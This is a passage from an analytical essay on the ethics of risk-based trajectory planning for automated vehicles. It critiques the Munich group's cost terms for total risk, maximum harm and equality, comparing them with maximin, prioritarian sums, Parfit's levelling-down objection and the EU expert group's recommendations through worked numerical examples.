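Leben's survival probabilities already account for the likelihood of a collision. If a car has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian, the pedestrian's chance of survival is 99.9999%, so this risk has little effect on the algorithm's choice. J_M ignores the likelihood of a collision and measures only how bad it would be.

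Geisslinger gives a reason for this in the dissertation, which Leben examined. The total-risk and equality terms use only R, so they cannot distinguish a likely minor collision from an unlikely severe one, but J_M can. In the truck and cyclist example, the greatest harms on the three trajectories are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, so trajectory 2 ranks best under J_M.

This choice is hard to defend if H literally means the chance of serious injury in a collision. Compared with trajectory 1, trajectory 2 raises the occupant's overall chance of serious injury from 0.2% to 1.2% without reducing the cyclist's, which stays at 1.8%.

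A defender of J_M can reply that a cyclist hit with harm 0.9 is probably more likely to die than one hit with harm 0.6. But squaring the harms would account for this without ignoring probability. Multiplying each squared harm by its collision probability gives totals of 0.0166, 0.0144 and 0.0256 for the three trajectories, so trajectory 2 ranks first here as well.

One practical advantage of J_M is that it gives the same result whether a bus carries four people or forty, so it is not affected by the planner counting every vehicle as one road user.

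### When tiny chances decide

In 1975, Harsanyi argued that anyone who followed maximin in daily life could never cross a street, because maximin considers only the worst possible result, however unlikely, and a car might kill them.

Leben's algorithm largely avoids this objection, because a tiny chance of death barely lowers a person's chance of survival. But tiny differences between people's worst prospects can still decide the choice. The book considers a robot shop assistant that refuses to sell cigarettes because they would reduce the customer's chance of survival by 0.00004%. Leben would let the customer's informed consent override the machine's assumptions about what is good for them. This would work better for a shop assistant than for a car, which, as Leben admits, will almost never have time to ask the people around it.

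Harsanyi's objection applies directly to J_M, as Geisslinger and colleagues showed with their own example. In option A, one person has a 1% chance of suffering a harm of 1, and a group of other people are certain to be unharmed. In option B, that person and everyone in the group are certain to suffer a harm of 0.99. J_M is 1 for A and 0.99 for B, so it ranks B above A, however large the group is. With ten people in the group, the total risk is 0.01 for A and 10.89 for B.

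Two features of J_M cause this result. It treats a 1% chance like a certainty, and it depends only on the person facing the greatest harm. Removing the first feature alone reverses the choice. If harm stands for the chance of death in a collision, the lowest chance of survival is 99% in option A and 1% in option B, so Leben's algorithm chooses A without counting the people in the group.

The dissertation gives a less extreme case, in which the choice is between certainly hitting two people, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and giving each a 50% chance of being hit with a harm of 1. J_M chooses the certain collisions. Some people might agree if they think of a harm of 1 as death and 0.6 as a broken leg. But if H is the chance of serious injury, the certain collisions give one person a 60% chance of serious injury instead of 50%, while the other's chance is 50% either way.

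### Which collisions are possible?

"The greatest possible harm" also needs a definition of "possible". The planner forecasts positions with a normal distribution, whose density never reaches zero, so every trajectory has some chance of hitting every road user in the forecast, even a pedestrian standing well back from the kerb. If J_M counts all of these collisions, its value will often depend on one that almost certainly won't happen.

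It would also give the car little reason to keep its distance. Moving half a metre away from a cyclist lowers the probability of a collision, but hardly changes how violent the collision would be. So J_M mostly rewards driving more slowly. That often helps, but it doesn't help decide where in the lane the car should be, which was the problem in the example of the truck and the cyclist.

The obvious remedy is to ignore collisions below some minimum probability. Neither paper's formula for J_M includes such a cut-off, and the choice of one can change the ranking. In the example, a cut-off of 1.5% leaves trajectory 2 in first place. A cut-off of 2.5% removes every collision on trajectories 1 and 3, so J_M is zero for both and trajectory 2 comes last. Real collision probabilities are much smaller, so a real cut-off would have to be smaller too, but it would still ignore a collision just below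 it while counting one just above it in full. Choosing the cut-off is partly a moral decision because it determines which dangers the car may disregard.

### Milder versions of the principle

A planner can give priority to the worst-off without ignoring probability. The simplest way is to minimise the greatest individual risk:

$$\max_i R_i(u)$$

Leben's book proposes something similar for comparing a car's possible paths. If a path has a score of 10 for the passenger and 80 for a cyclist, it gets the higher score, 80, whereas a utilitarian would add the two and give it 90. Leben predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions in total, while a car that ranks paths by their highest individual score might have fewer fatal ones.

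In the example, the greatest individual risks on trajectories 1, 2 and 3 are 0.018, 0.018 and 0.016, so this rule selects trajectory 3. Leximin also selects trajectory 3, and it ranks the other two as well. They tie on the cyclist's risk, so leximin compares the occupant's risk, which is 0.002 on trajectory 1 and 0.012 on trajectory 2, and ranks trajectory 1 second.

Both rules still give absolute priority to the worst-off person. They rank trajectory 3 above trajectory 1, although trajectory 3 lowers the cyclist's risk by only 0.002 and raises the occupant's by 0.014, seven times as much. The ranking would be the same if the ratio were seven hundred, as long as the occupant did not become the worst-off person.

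Prioritarianism, a view in moral philosophy, avoids this by giving extra weight to the worse-off without giving them all of it. A planner can do this by raising each person's risk to a power k before adding:

$$\sum_i R_i(u)^k,\qquad k>1$$

When k is 2, a risk twice as large counts four times as much. The table compares the results, with squared risks in millionths.

| Rule | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 | Choice |
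|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest harm (J_M, with γ = 1) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Greatest individual risk | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 3 |
| Leximin | 0.018, then 0.002 | 0.018, then 0.012 | 0.016, then 0.016 | 3 |
| Sum of squared risks | 328 | 468 | 512 | 1 |

Each trajectory ranks first under at least one version of the principle. With squared risks, the planner makes the same choice as J_B, because the occupant's large gain outweighs the cyclist's small loss even after the extra weighting. Raising the power k gives the worst-off person more weight until the greatest risk dominates the sum, and when k is above about 5.9 the planner chooses trajectory 3.

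The prioritarian sum seems the most defensible of these rules. It can keep a cyclist from being exposed to a large risk so that many others gain a little, but it doesn't require everyone else to give up almost anything to make the worst-off person slightly safer. However, somebody has to choose k, and the idea of priority doesn't determine its value.

### Risk beforehand or injury afterwards?

Much of the disagreement between these rules comes from an ambiguity in "worst-off". It can mean the person with the worst prospects before anything has happened (the ex-ante view) or the person hurt most if a collision occurs (the ex-post view). The greatest individual risk measures prospects, while J_M measures outcomes but, unusually, ignores how likely they are.

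Changing the order of two calculations moves a planner from one view to the other. Squaring p × H gives priority to people with worse prospects and, in the example, selects trajectory 1. Squaring H before multiplying by p gives priority to people who end up with worse injuries and selects trajectory 2.

The outcome view can favour the people with the worst injuries only if H measures how bad an injury is. If H is just the chance of serious injury, each person is either seriously injured or not. Everyone who is seriously injured then counts as equally badly off and gets the same extra weight, so adding up the weighted expected injuries gives the same ranking as J_B.

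One argument for looking at prospects is that they are what the car imposes on people when it picks a trajectory. A cyclist can reasonably object to facing a much greater risk than anyone else, whether or not a collision follows. Looking only at outcomes can also lead to choices that nobody affected would want, as happened when J_M selected trajectory 2 under the literal meaning of H.

But lowering the greatest individual risk can make it more likely that somebody gets hurt. Suppose a car can expose either one cyclist to a 10% chance of serious injury or ten pedestrians to a 5% chance each. Under this rule, the car exposes the pedestrians, because 5% is less than 10%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one person is seriously injured rises from 10% to 40%, and an injured pedestrian would be no better off than an injured cyclist. This should trouble anyone who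 cares about the worst-off because serious injuries are so bad for the people who suffer them.

Prospects also depend on the period over which the planner measures them, and the Munich planner looks only two seconds ahead. Suppose that people who always cycle face the greatest risk over a year. In one encounter, the car has two possible trajectories. The first gives its occupant a risk of 0.020 and a cyclist a risk of 0.010, and the second gives them risks of 0.018 and 0.017. The occupant is worst off either way, so a planner that minimises the greatest individual risk picks the second trajectory, which adds 0.007 to the cyclist's risk. If this happened often, the rule would increase the risk to the people who already face the most over the year.

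People who always walk or cycle are closer to what Rawls meant by the least advantaged. A regulator following Rawls could compare whole cost functions by the yearly risk each would bring to these people, and approve the one with the lowest. That function might not contain a worst-off term.

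## The case for equal treatment

On trajectory 3, the cyclist and the car's occupant each face a risk of 0.016. This trajectory has the highest total risk of the three, but it is the only one that divides the risk evenly. Many people would count that in its favour, since the two have an equal claim to safety. The cost function includes this idea through its equality term, J_E, which measures how much road users' risks differ. But "equal treatment" can mean several other things, most of which have little to do with J_E.

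### Five meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment can mean impartiality, so that a 1% risk counts the same whoever faces it. All three moral terms work this way. If the cyclist and the occupant swapped their figures, J_B, J_M and J_E would keep the same values. Impartiality is therefore no reason to add J_E to a cost function that already contains J_B.

Equal treatment can also mean ignoring traits such as age and sex, which the Munich planner does by leaving them out of its harm model. Lorente (2020), in *Driven towards a moral crash*, questions whether ignoring age treats people equally. The paper discusses a case from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman and will kill both if it does nothing. Lin thinks choosing by age would be as wrong as choosing by race or religion. Lorente replies that age is different, because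 everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. If cars always spared the younger person, everyone would start life with the best chance of being spared and that chance would fall as they aged, so people would get the same treatment over a lifetime.

This argument doesn't work for people who were already old when the cars arrived, because they would never have had the protection when they were young. Ignoring age would also treat everyone the same over a lifetime, so equality alone gives no reason to favour the young.

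When a car can protect only one of two people, equal treatment may mean giving each of them the same chance, for instance by tossing a coin. For vulnerable road users, it may mean equal protection. A collision with a car usually injures a cyclist much more severely than the car's occupant, so the car may have to behave differently around cyclists to make them equally safe.

Finally, equal treatment can mean that everyone in the scene faces the same risk. J_E measures only this one of the five meanings. It is zero, its best possible value, whenever all the risks are equal, whether they are small or large.

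### From organ transplants to traffic

When Geisslinger and colleagues proposed their three principles in 2021, they compared them to principles for rationing medical treatment. The medical principles came from Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel's *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), which is about who should get organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds when there are too few. The paper sorts eight simple principles into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefits, and promoting and rewarding social usefulness. Geisslinger and colleagues left out social usefulness and kept the other three labels.

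The labels had different meanings in the medical paper, however. Favouring the worst-off meant treating the sickest or the youngest first, maximising benefits meant saving the most lives or the most years of life, and treating people equally meant using a lottery or a queue. Doctors cannot divide one heart among five patients, so Persad and colleagues reasoned that equal treatment requires giving each patient an equal chance of getting it.

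They rejected queues, which favour people who are wealthy, well informed and able to travel quickly. They preferred lotteries, which are hard to corrupt and prevent small differences between patients from deciding who lives. But a lottery ignores whether a patient stands to gain 40 years of life or four months, so they would use one only alongside other principles.

Risk is already a chance, and it can take any value, so a car can often give two people equal risk. In this respect, equal risk is a fairly natural translation of an equal chance of a transplant. But a lottery for a heart doesn't change the number of hearts, whereas the choice of trajectory changes the total risk. A car can therefore make two people's risks equal by raising the lower one. Geisslinger used the fact that total risk can change to argue for J_B, but the same fact also causes most of the problems with J_E.

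A real lottery would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a car is certain to hit one of two people, causing a harm of 1, and the planner can only choose which. J_E is 1 for both options, so it gives no guidance. Tossing a coin would give each person a 50% chance of escaping without adding any danger. J_E cannot reflect this because the planner scores each trajectory separately, not the procedure for choosing between them.

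Geisslinger considered random choice but rejected it, arguing that it would be hard to justify taking any trajectory other than the best one found, and that J_E already covers the egalitarian side of randomness. The coin toss shows that J_E doesn't cover it. The argument for taking the best trajectory also doesn't apply when two trajectories tie, or when they differ by less than the likely error in the estimates. In such cases, a lottery would at least stop the same small error from counting against the same kind of person at every encounter. The car would have to stick to the result, because a new toss every tenth of a second would make it weave.

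### How J_E measures inequality

The 2021 version of J_E adds up the differences in risk between every pair of road users:

$$J_E(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\left|R_i(u)-R_j(u)\right|$$

The vertical bars give the size of each difference, regardless of which risk is larger. In 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues divided the sum by the number of pairs, which is n(n−1)/2:

$$J_E(u)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\left|R_i(u)-R_j(u)\right|$$

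J_E is then the average gap in risk between two road users. If three people face risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the gaps are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, which add up to 0.06 and average 0.02. As with J_B, the division doesn't change how the term ranks trajectories on its own, but it matters when the planner adds J_E to other terms. Two road users form one pair and twenty form 190, so the undivided sum would grow quickly as a street got busier.

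The example of the truck and the cyclist has only one pair, so both versions give the same result. The gap is 0.016 on trajectory 1, 0.006 on trajectory 2 and zero on trajectory 3. J_E therefore ranks trajectory 3 first and trajectory 1 last, the reverse of the ranking under J_B.

### Why share the risk evenly?

The best argument for equal risk starts from the fact that everyone who uses the roads puts some risk on other people and accepts some in return. This exchange seems fair when the risks are similar, but not when one person carries far more than the rest. Getting everyone else home a little sooner would be a poor justification for that person's extra risk. An equal share is a sensible starting point unless someone can show a good reason for a different split. Geisslinger describes equality as the usual default in groups that value cooperation and harmony.

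The person's complaint is partly about how their risk compares with other people's. A cyclist might accept a risk of 0.01 if everyone nearby faced about the same, but object if the car had chosen a trajectory that left everyone else with almost none. J_B compares these situations only by their total risk, and a rule based only on the greatest individual risk ranks them equally.

The 2023 paper adds J_E for a similar reason, to stop the planner from getting a low total risk by putting exceptionally high risks on a few individuals. In Geisslinger's two-person case, J_B favours a risk of 0.5 for one person and none for the other, while J_E favours a risk of 0.3 for each. J_E also gives the intuitive answer in the modified trolley problem, which is to hit the five people who would be hurt less. The sum of the gaps is 1 if the vehicle hits them and 5 if it hits the one person.

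But J_E gives less protection against exceptional risks as more people come into the scene. If one person faces a risk of r and everyone else is safe, the average gap is

$$J_E=\frac{(n-1)\,r}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2r}{n}$$

A risk of 0.3 to one person produces a J_E of 0.3 when there are two road users, but only 0.03 when there are twenty. The person is no safer in the larger group, and more people are better off than they are.

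J_E also has the same value when one person out of twenty is in danger as when nineteen are, because both situations have nineteen gaps of the same size. For this reason, Geisslinger and colleagues found that it could not settle the ordinary trolley problem, where J_E is 5 whether the vehicle kills one person or five.

Geisslinger mentions the difference between the highest and lowest risk as another possible measure. It would stay at 0.3 however many safe people were nearby, so it would better protect a single person from an exceptional risk. But it would be the same whether one person or nineteen were in danger.

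### What the EU expert group asked for

The European Commission's expert group was more interested in equal protection for vulnerable road users. Its 14 independent members, chaired by the social psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, made twenty recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The fifth is that researchers should find out which categories of road user suffer disproportionate harm for the time they spend on the road. Manufacturers might then have to calibrate their vehicles to reduce large disparities.

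Suppose cyclists account for a much larger share of deaths than of the hours people spend on the road, and cars are involved in many of those deaths. Regulators could ask manufacturers for evidence that their cars reduce the risk to cyclists. The cars might slow down near cyclists or give them more room, even if that meant leaving less room for other people. The report also discusses extra caution around young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired vision, who may not hear an electric car coming.

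According to the report, this would correct an existing inequality and would not place a higher value on cyclists' safety. Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, likewise explains in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that vulnerable people should get different treatment so that they are as safe as others, not safer.

The group attached three conditions: cars must reliably detect the people in question, those people must suffer a high rate of harm relative to their time on the road, and protecting them must not raise the total harm to another category above its current level. Under a separate recommendation, no category should face more risk from automated vehicles than a suitable benchmark based on conventional driving.

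Geisslinger presents J_E, together with a harm model that accounts for cyclists' vulnerability, as a response to this request. It will often help, because cyclists and pedestrians usually face the greater risk. But the group was comparing categories of people over long periods, whereas J_E compares only the people in the scene over the next two seconds. Suppose a car is close to a truck, with a risk of 0.012 to the car's occupant and 0.004 to a cyclist, and moving towards the cyclist would make both risks 0.010. J_E ranks the move as better, even though it more than doubles the cyclist's risk and raises the total from 0.016 to 0.020. If cyclists already suffer a disproportionate share of injuries, this makes the disparity worse.

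The group's conditions are a better safeguard than anything in J_E, but they are incomplete. Imagine that cyclists and car occupants suffer harm at the same rate today, and that automated cars could cut it by half for cyclists and by four-fifths for occupants. Cars that cut it by only half for both would produce less disparity, and nobody would be worse off than now. But occupants would be less safe than they could have been, with no benefit to cyclists. The group probably wouldn't welcome this, since it wanted to reduce the harm to vulnerable people, but a comparison with today's level of harm doesn't rule it out.

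### Levelling down

Levelling down means making outcomes more equal by making someone worse off and nobody better off. Geisslinger and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2021. In option A, two people are certain to die. In option B, one has a 1% chance of suffering a harm of 0.01, and the other is certain to be unharmed. The gap in risk is zero in option A and 0.0001 in option B, so a planner that used only J_E would choose option A, killing both people.

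The Munich planner's ceiling on acceptable risk would normally exclude option A before the cost function was applied. The ceiling wouldn't exclude milder cases. For example, J_E ranks trajectory 2 above trajectory 1, even though trajectory 2 makes the occupant six times as likely to suffer a serious injury and leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged.

A small increase in one person's risk narrows the gaps to everyone at higher risk and widens the gaps to everyone else. J_E therefore falls if the people at higher risk outnumber those at the same or lower risk. This means a planner can improve its J_E score by slightly raising the risk to someone in the safer half of the people in the scene.

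The philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. He argued that if inequality is bad in itself, then a misfortune that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level must be good in one way, even though it helps nobody. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe.

Parfit suggested that some people who call themselves egalitarians are really prioritarians, who care how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. He compared this to people on a mountain, who struggle to breathe because of how high up they are and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down.

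The sum of squared risks is a prioritarian rule. It can never favour levelling down, because raising anyone's risk without lowering somebody else's always increases the sum. It also gives extra protection to people at high risk, which was much of the purpose of J_E in the 2023 paper. The sum of squared risks is therefore probably a better choice for anyone drawn to J_E out of concern for the cyclist.

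Some egalitarians accept Parfit's description of levelling down but deny that it is a problem. They hold that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can make a situation better in one respect but much worse overall. On this view, two certain deaths are more equal than a tiny risk to one person, but the loss of life matters far more. The Munich group took a similar position in practice by combining J_E with the other terms, although the combined planner may still level down, depending on the weights.

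The philosopher Larry Temkin defended this kind of egalitarianism in *Inequality* (1993). The levelling-down objection seems to depend on the assumption that a situation cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Temkin pointed out that people often reject this assumption elsewhere. For example, many would think it bad if the wickedest people had the best lives and the kindest had the worst, even if a different arrangement would benefit nobody. This is a reasonable reply to the general objection, but it doesn't show that a difference in risk lasting two seconds is the kind of inequality that matters in itself.

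Another reply is that inequality is objectionable only when it comes from treating people unfairly. Parfit distinguished this view from the belief that unequal outcomes are bad in themselves, and the levelling-down objection doesn't apply to it. The view also fits the best argument for equal risk, in which a cyclist complains about carrying the danger while others get the benefit. But the cyclist gains nothing when the car makes its occupant less safe. J_E measures the gap in risk, regardless of how it arose or whether closing it helps anyone, so this reply defends a kind of equality that J_E doesn't measure.

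The disagreement affects whether J_E belongs in a cost function at all. Persad and colleagues call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something morally relevant, and flawed if it takes account of something irrelevant. An insufficient principle can be useful in combination with others, but a flawed one undermines any system that includes it. J_E is merely insufficient if equal risk has some value of its own, but it is flawed if Parfit's objection succeeds, because it rewards raising the occupant's risk when nobody gains.

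### What counts as one road user?

J_E is unusually sensitive to which people the planner includes. In the example with the two certain deaths, Geisslinger and colleagues compared only the two victims. Adding the car's occupant, who is unharmed in both options, reverses the choice in favour of option B, because option A then has two gaps of 1 and option B has two gaps of 0.0001. The objection still stands, because one of the two victims could be the occupant.

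Geisslinger's dissertation also lengthens the list of risks by applying J_E to the separate risks from each possible collision instead of each road user's total. The planner counts only collisions that involve its own car, so using totals would overstate its occupants' risk relative to other people's, and J_E would tend to shift risk onto those people. With a truck and a cyclist nearby, J_E compares four figures: the occupant's risk from the truck, the truck driver's risk from the car, the occupant's risk from the cyclist and the cyclist's risk from the car.

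The invented example left out the truck driver's risk and the occupant's risk from hitting the cyclist because both are small. The table shows the average gap with both included as zero.

| Risks compared | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant and cyclist | 0.0160 | 0.0060 | 0 | 3 |
| Occupant, cyclist and truck driver | 0.0120 | 0.0120 | 0.0107 | 3 |
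| All four collision risks | 0.0093 | 0.0110 | 0.0107 | 1 |

With all four risks on the list, J_E selects trajectory 1, the same as J_B. Raising the occupant's risk still narrows the gap to the cyclist, but it also widens the gaps to the two entries at zero. If the list had four or more entries at zero, J_E would rank all three trajectories in the same order as J_B. Levelling down is therefore most likely when few people are nearby or most of them are in danger. A planner could also change its ethical ranking by including a few more pedestrians who are in no danger.

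A full bus creates a different difficulty because the planner lists it as one road user, like a lone cyclist. Suppose one trajectory gives the cyclist a risk of 0.010 and each of forty bus passengers 0.004, and another gives everyone 0.007. With one entry for the cyclist and one for the bus, the total is 0.014 on both trajectories, so J_B rates them equally and J_E selects the second. But across all 41 people, the second trajectory raises the expected number of serious injuries from 0.17 to about 0.29, because it lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.003 and raises each passenger's risk by the same amount.

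The EU expert group avoided this problem by measuring exposure in person-hours, so forty passengers on a bus for an hour count as forty hours of road use. A planner cannot easily do the same, because it has no count of the people inside other vehicles. It might have a count for its own car, but using that number while counting every other vehicle as one person would favour its own passengers. It could also use a typical number for each type of vehicle, but this would give an empty bus the same weight as a crowded one.

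## Adding the three principles in one weighted cost function

In the example with the truck and the cyclist, J_B selects trajectory 1, J_M selects trajectory 2 and J_E selects trajectory 3. A planner that includes all three terms needs a way to settle such disagreements. The Munich planner multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

$$J_{risk}(u)=w_B\,J_B(u)+w_M\,J_M(u)+w_E\,J_E(u)$$

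The 2023 version also subtracts a term for road users who are responsible for the danger, but Geisslinger and colleagues left this term out of their simulations.

### Why use all three?

Each term leaves out something that matters. J_B leaves out how the risk is shared among people, J_E leaves out the total risk, and J_M leaves out how likely a collision is. Geisslinger and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no single principle could meet every demand of an ethical risk assessment. Persad and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about scarce medical treatment.

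The dissertation supports this with three choices between options A and B, each affecting two people. In every choice, option A is best under one principle and option B is best under the other two. Geisslinger expects many people to find option B more intuitive.

| Case | Option A | Option B | Principle that selects A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1, the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | J_B |
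| Equal disaster | Both are certain to suffer harm 1 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe | J_E |
| Certain injuries | The two are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1 | J_M |

Although two of the three principles favor option B, a weighted sum can still select the other option, because one term can outweigh the other two if its values differ enough between the options. The next table gives new calculations of the two costs, using the 2023 averages and a harm exponent of 1. The weights in the middle row are the average answers to Geisslinger's survey.

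| Weights (w_B, w_E, w_M) | Concentrated risk: A / B | Equal disaster: A / B | Certain injuries: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.04 | 0.42 / 0.50 |
| 0.535, 0.117, 0.347 | 0.54 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.04 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| 0.833, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.52 / 0.50 |

With equal weights or the survey's weights, the sum selects option A in the case of the certain injuries, the same choice the dissertation uses to show what is wrong with J_M. The greatest harm differs by 0.4 between the two options, while the average risk differs by 0.05 and the gap by 0.1, so J_M determines the choice unless its weight is much smaller than w_B.

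Weights in the ratio 10:1:1, as in the last row, select option B in every case. No weights could do this without the equality term, J_E, because selecting B in the case of concentrated risk would require 0.4w_M to be greater than 0.05w_B, and selecting it in the case of the certain injuries would require the reverse. This is a fairly good reason to have three terms instead of two.

Geisslinger's cases show that J_B, J_E and J_M each go wrong on their own, but they are a weaker reason to think that only a combination will work. The sum of squared risks, a single prioritarian rule with no weights to set, also selects option B in all three cases, and so does minimising the greatest individual risk.

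The sum has practical advantages too. Planners already add up weighted costs for comfort and speed, so moral terms are easy to add, and countries could set their own weights. In their published code, Geisslinger and colleagues keep the weights in separate settings files, so anyone can turn the ethical planner into a selfish one by loading another file. According to the 2021 paper, investigators could also explain a decision afterwards by identifying which principle dominated it.

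*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the Munich formulation as the cost for a driving program that learns by trial and error. The program earns rewards for driving well, but it has to keep its expected cost over time below a fixed limit, and training raises the penalty whenever the cost goes over. The limit sets how much danger the program may accept in return for a faster journey, while trade-offs between the principles still depend on the weights.

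### From plain sums to averages

In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues also multiplied the whole sum by a time discount:

$$J_{total}(u)=\delta^{\,t}\,J_{risk}(u)$$

Here δ is a number no greater than 1, and t is the number of time steps until the danger arises. For illustration, if δ were 0.9 and each step lasted a tenth of a second, a danger half a second away would keep 59% of its cost, and one two seconds away would keep 12%. The reason given for this discount is that a car can usually still brake or swerve to avoid a collision five seconds away, but has few options when the collision is half a second away.

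The discount shrinks all three terms by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative importance at any one moment, but it favours trajectories that delay the danger. Geisslinger later dropped it, partly because it was one more number to choose, and partly because the planner keeps only each person's highest risk over the whole trajectory.

The plain sums for J_B and J_E were a bigger problem, because they grow with the number of road users, while J_M never exceeds 1. The averages used in 2023 keep every term between 0 and 1.

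Terms with the same range can still have very different typical values. J_M is usually far larger than the other two terms because it contains no probability. With the survey's weights and no exponent, lowering the greatest harm by 0.1 makes up for raising the average risk by 0.065. For two people, that would mean about 130 more serious injuries per thousand encounters. The harm exponent γ reduces this imbalance by shrinking J_M, since raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller.

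The dissertation also requires the three weights to add up to 1, and uses a separate weight to balance risk as a whole against speed and lane position. The three weights therefore set only how much each principle counts relative to the others, so a planner with sensible values for all three could still drive dangerously if the separate weight were too low.

### What the trolley problem tests

Geisslinger and colleagues tried out their sum on the ordinary trolley problem and on the variant with five lesser injuries. With the plain sums of 2021, the terms are:

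| Outcome | J_B | J_E | J_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person dies | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Five people die | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Five people suffer harm 0.2 each | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the ordinary problem, J_E and J_M are the same for both choices. The weighted cost is 4w_B higher for killing five people than for killing one, so the vehicle kills the one person whenever w_B is above zero. In the variant, J_B is the same for both choices. The weighted cost is 4w_E + 0.8w_M higher for hitting the one person than for hitting the five, so the vehicle hits the five if w_E or w_M is above zero.

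J_E is tied only because the calculation leaves out the ego vehicle, which the paper includes in its list of risks. If the vehicle's unharmed occupant counts as a seventh road user, J_E is 6 when one person dies and 10 when five die, so J_E and J_B are both lower when one person dies. The decision stays the same but no longer depends on J_B alone.

Neither problem tests the weights, because the terms that aren't tied always agree. The terms conflict if the five would each suffer a harm of h, between 0.2 and 1. J_B is then lower for hitting the one person, while J_M is lower for hitting the five. With equal weights and the occupant included, hitting the one person costs 8 units and hitting the five costs 16h, so the vehicle hits the five if h is below 0.5. At h = 0.45, the five suffer 2.25 times as much harm in total as the one person would.

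Without the occupant, the costs are 7 and 11h, and the decision switches at a harm of about 0.64. So for harms between 0.5 and 0.64, the decision depends on whether the planner counts the occupant, who is in no danger.

### Can suitable weights answer Keeling?

The 2021 paper also claims that the right weights would overcome all of Keeling's challenges to maximin, but gives no calculation. Two of his cases are easy to check: a 0.1% chance of killing the passenger versus certain paralysis, and the passenger's death versus lifelong injuries to several pedestrians.

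Suppose that death is a harm of 1 and paralysis or another lifelong injury is a harm of 0.9. To keep things simple, use the plain sums and set w_E to zero. In the paralysis case, the sum selects the small chance of death if

$$0.001\,w_B+w_M<0.9\,w_B+0.9\,w_M$$

This holds whenever w_M is less than about nine times w_B, so most weights that anyone would propose give the sensible answer.

If m pedestrians would be injured in the other case, the sum lets the passenger die when

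$$w_B+w_M<0.9\,m\,w_B+0.9\,w_M$$

With equal weights, two pedestrians are enough. This supports the claim in one respect, because the weighted sum, unlike maximin, depends on how many pedestrians would be injured.

The view that one death is worse than five lifelong injuries, but not worse than a hundred, is hard to represent with a weighted sum. The sum ranks one death as worse than five such injuries only if w_M is at least 35 times w_B. But with those weights, it also ranks a 0.1% chance of death as worse than certain paralysis. Any weights that avoid this result favor the trajectory in which the passenger dies when three or more pedestrians are at risk.

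The better remedy is to change the harm scale. How many lifelong injuries equal one death is a question about harm, and it is hard to answer by adjusting weights. If a lifelong injury counted as 0.15 instead of 0.9, J_B alone would choose the small chance of death in the paralysis case. It would also protect the passenger when the alternative was five lifelong injuries, but not when it was seven. In the Munich group's actual model, death and paralysis would both count as 1. J_M would then tie in the paralysis case and J_B would make the sensible choice, but a death would count no more than a lifelong injury.

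The 2023 changes make the claim harder to defend on a scale that does rank death above paralysis. With the survey's weights, a γ of 40, and again a harm of 0.9 for paralysis, the exponent leaves the harm of 1 unchanged but shrinks 0.9 to 0.015, so paralysis now counts for very little in J_M compared with death. If the only other road user is a bystander in no danger, the 0.1% chance of death still has a slightly lower sum and is selected. With two such bystanders, the averages for J_B and J_E fall far enough that certain paralysis is selected instead.

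### How much the exponent decides

According to the dissertation, Geisslinger chose γ empirically, to bring the average value of J_M into a similar range to the other terms. The value of γ can change which trajectory is chosen as much as the weights can. The following costs are for the truck and the cyclist, and all use the survey's weights.

| Harm exponent | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 | Choice |
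|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.3195 | 0.2169 | 0.2862 | 2 |
| γ = 40 | 0.0124 | 0.0087 | 0.0086 | 3 |
| γ = 100 | 0.0072 | 0.0087 | 0.0086 | 1 |

At γ = 1, J_M makes up at least 96% of every trajectory's cost, so the planner picks the trajectory whose greatest harm is lowest. At γ = 100, J_M is almost zero, and the result depends on J_B and J_E. At γ = 40, the harm of 0.9 on trajectory 1 still adds noticeably to the cost, but the harm of 0.8 on trajectory 3 adds less than a hundredth as much. The cost function therefore treats trajectory 3 almost as if it avoided a severe collision, although its greatest harm is only slightly lower than trajectory 1's.

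As γ increases, the selected trajectory changes from 2 to 3 at about 34, and from 3 to 1 at about 53. Aiming for a "similar range" doesn't determine which trajectory is selected, because the result depends on which terms are matched. Matching the average of J_M across these trajectories to the average of J_B takes a γ of about 31, which selects trajectory 2, while matching it to the average of J_E takes about 36, which selects trajectory 3.

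A smaller w_M would also have reduced the influence of J_M, while keeping the differences between harms in proportion. With γ at 1 and the other two weights unchanged, trajectory 3 would not win at any value of w_M. The choice of exponent therefore brings the terms to the same scale but is also a moral judgement that reducing a very severe harm matters enormously and reducing a moderate one hardly matters at all. At γ = 40, cutting the greatest harm from 1 to 0.9 lowers J_M by 0.985, while cutting it from 0.6 to 0.1 lowers it by about a billionth.

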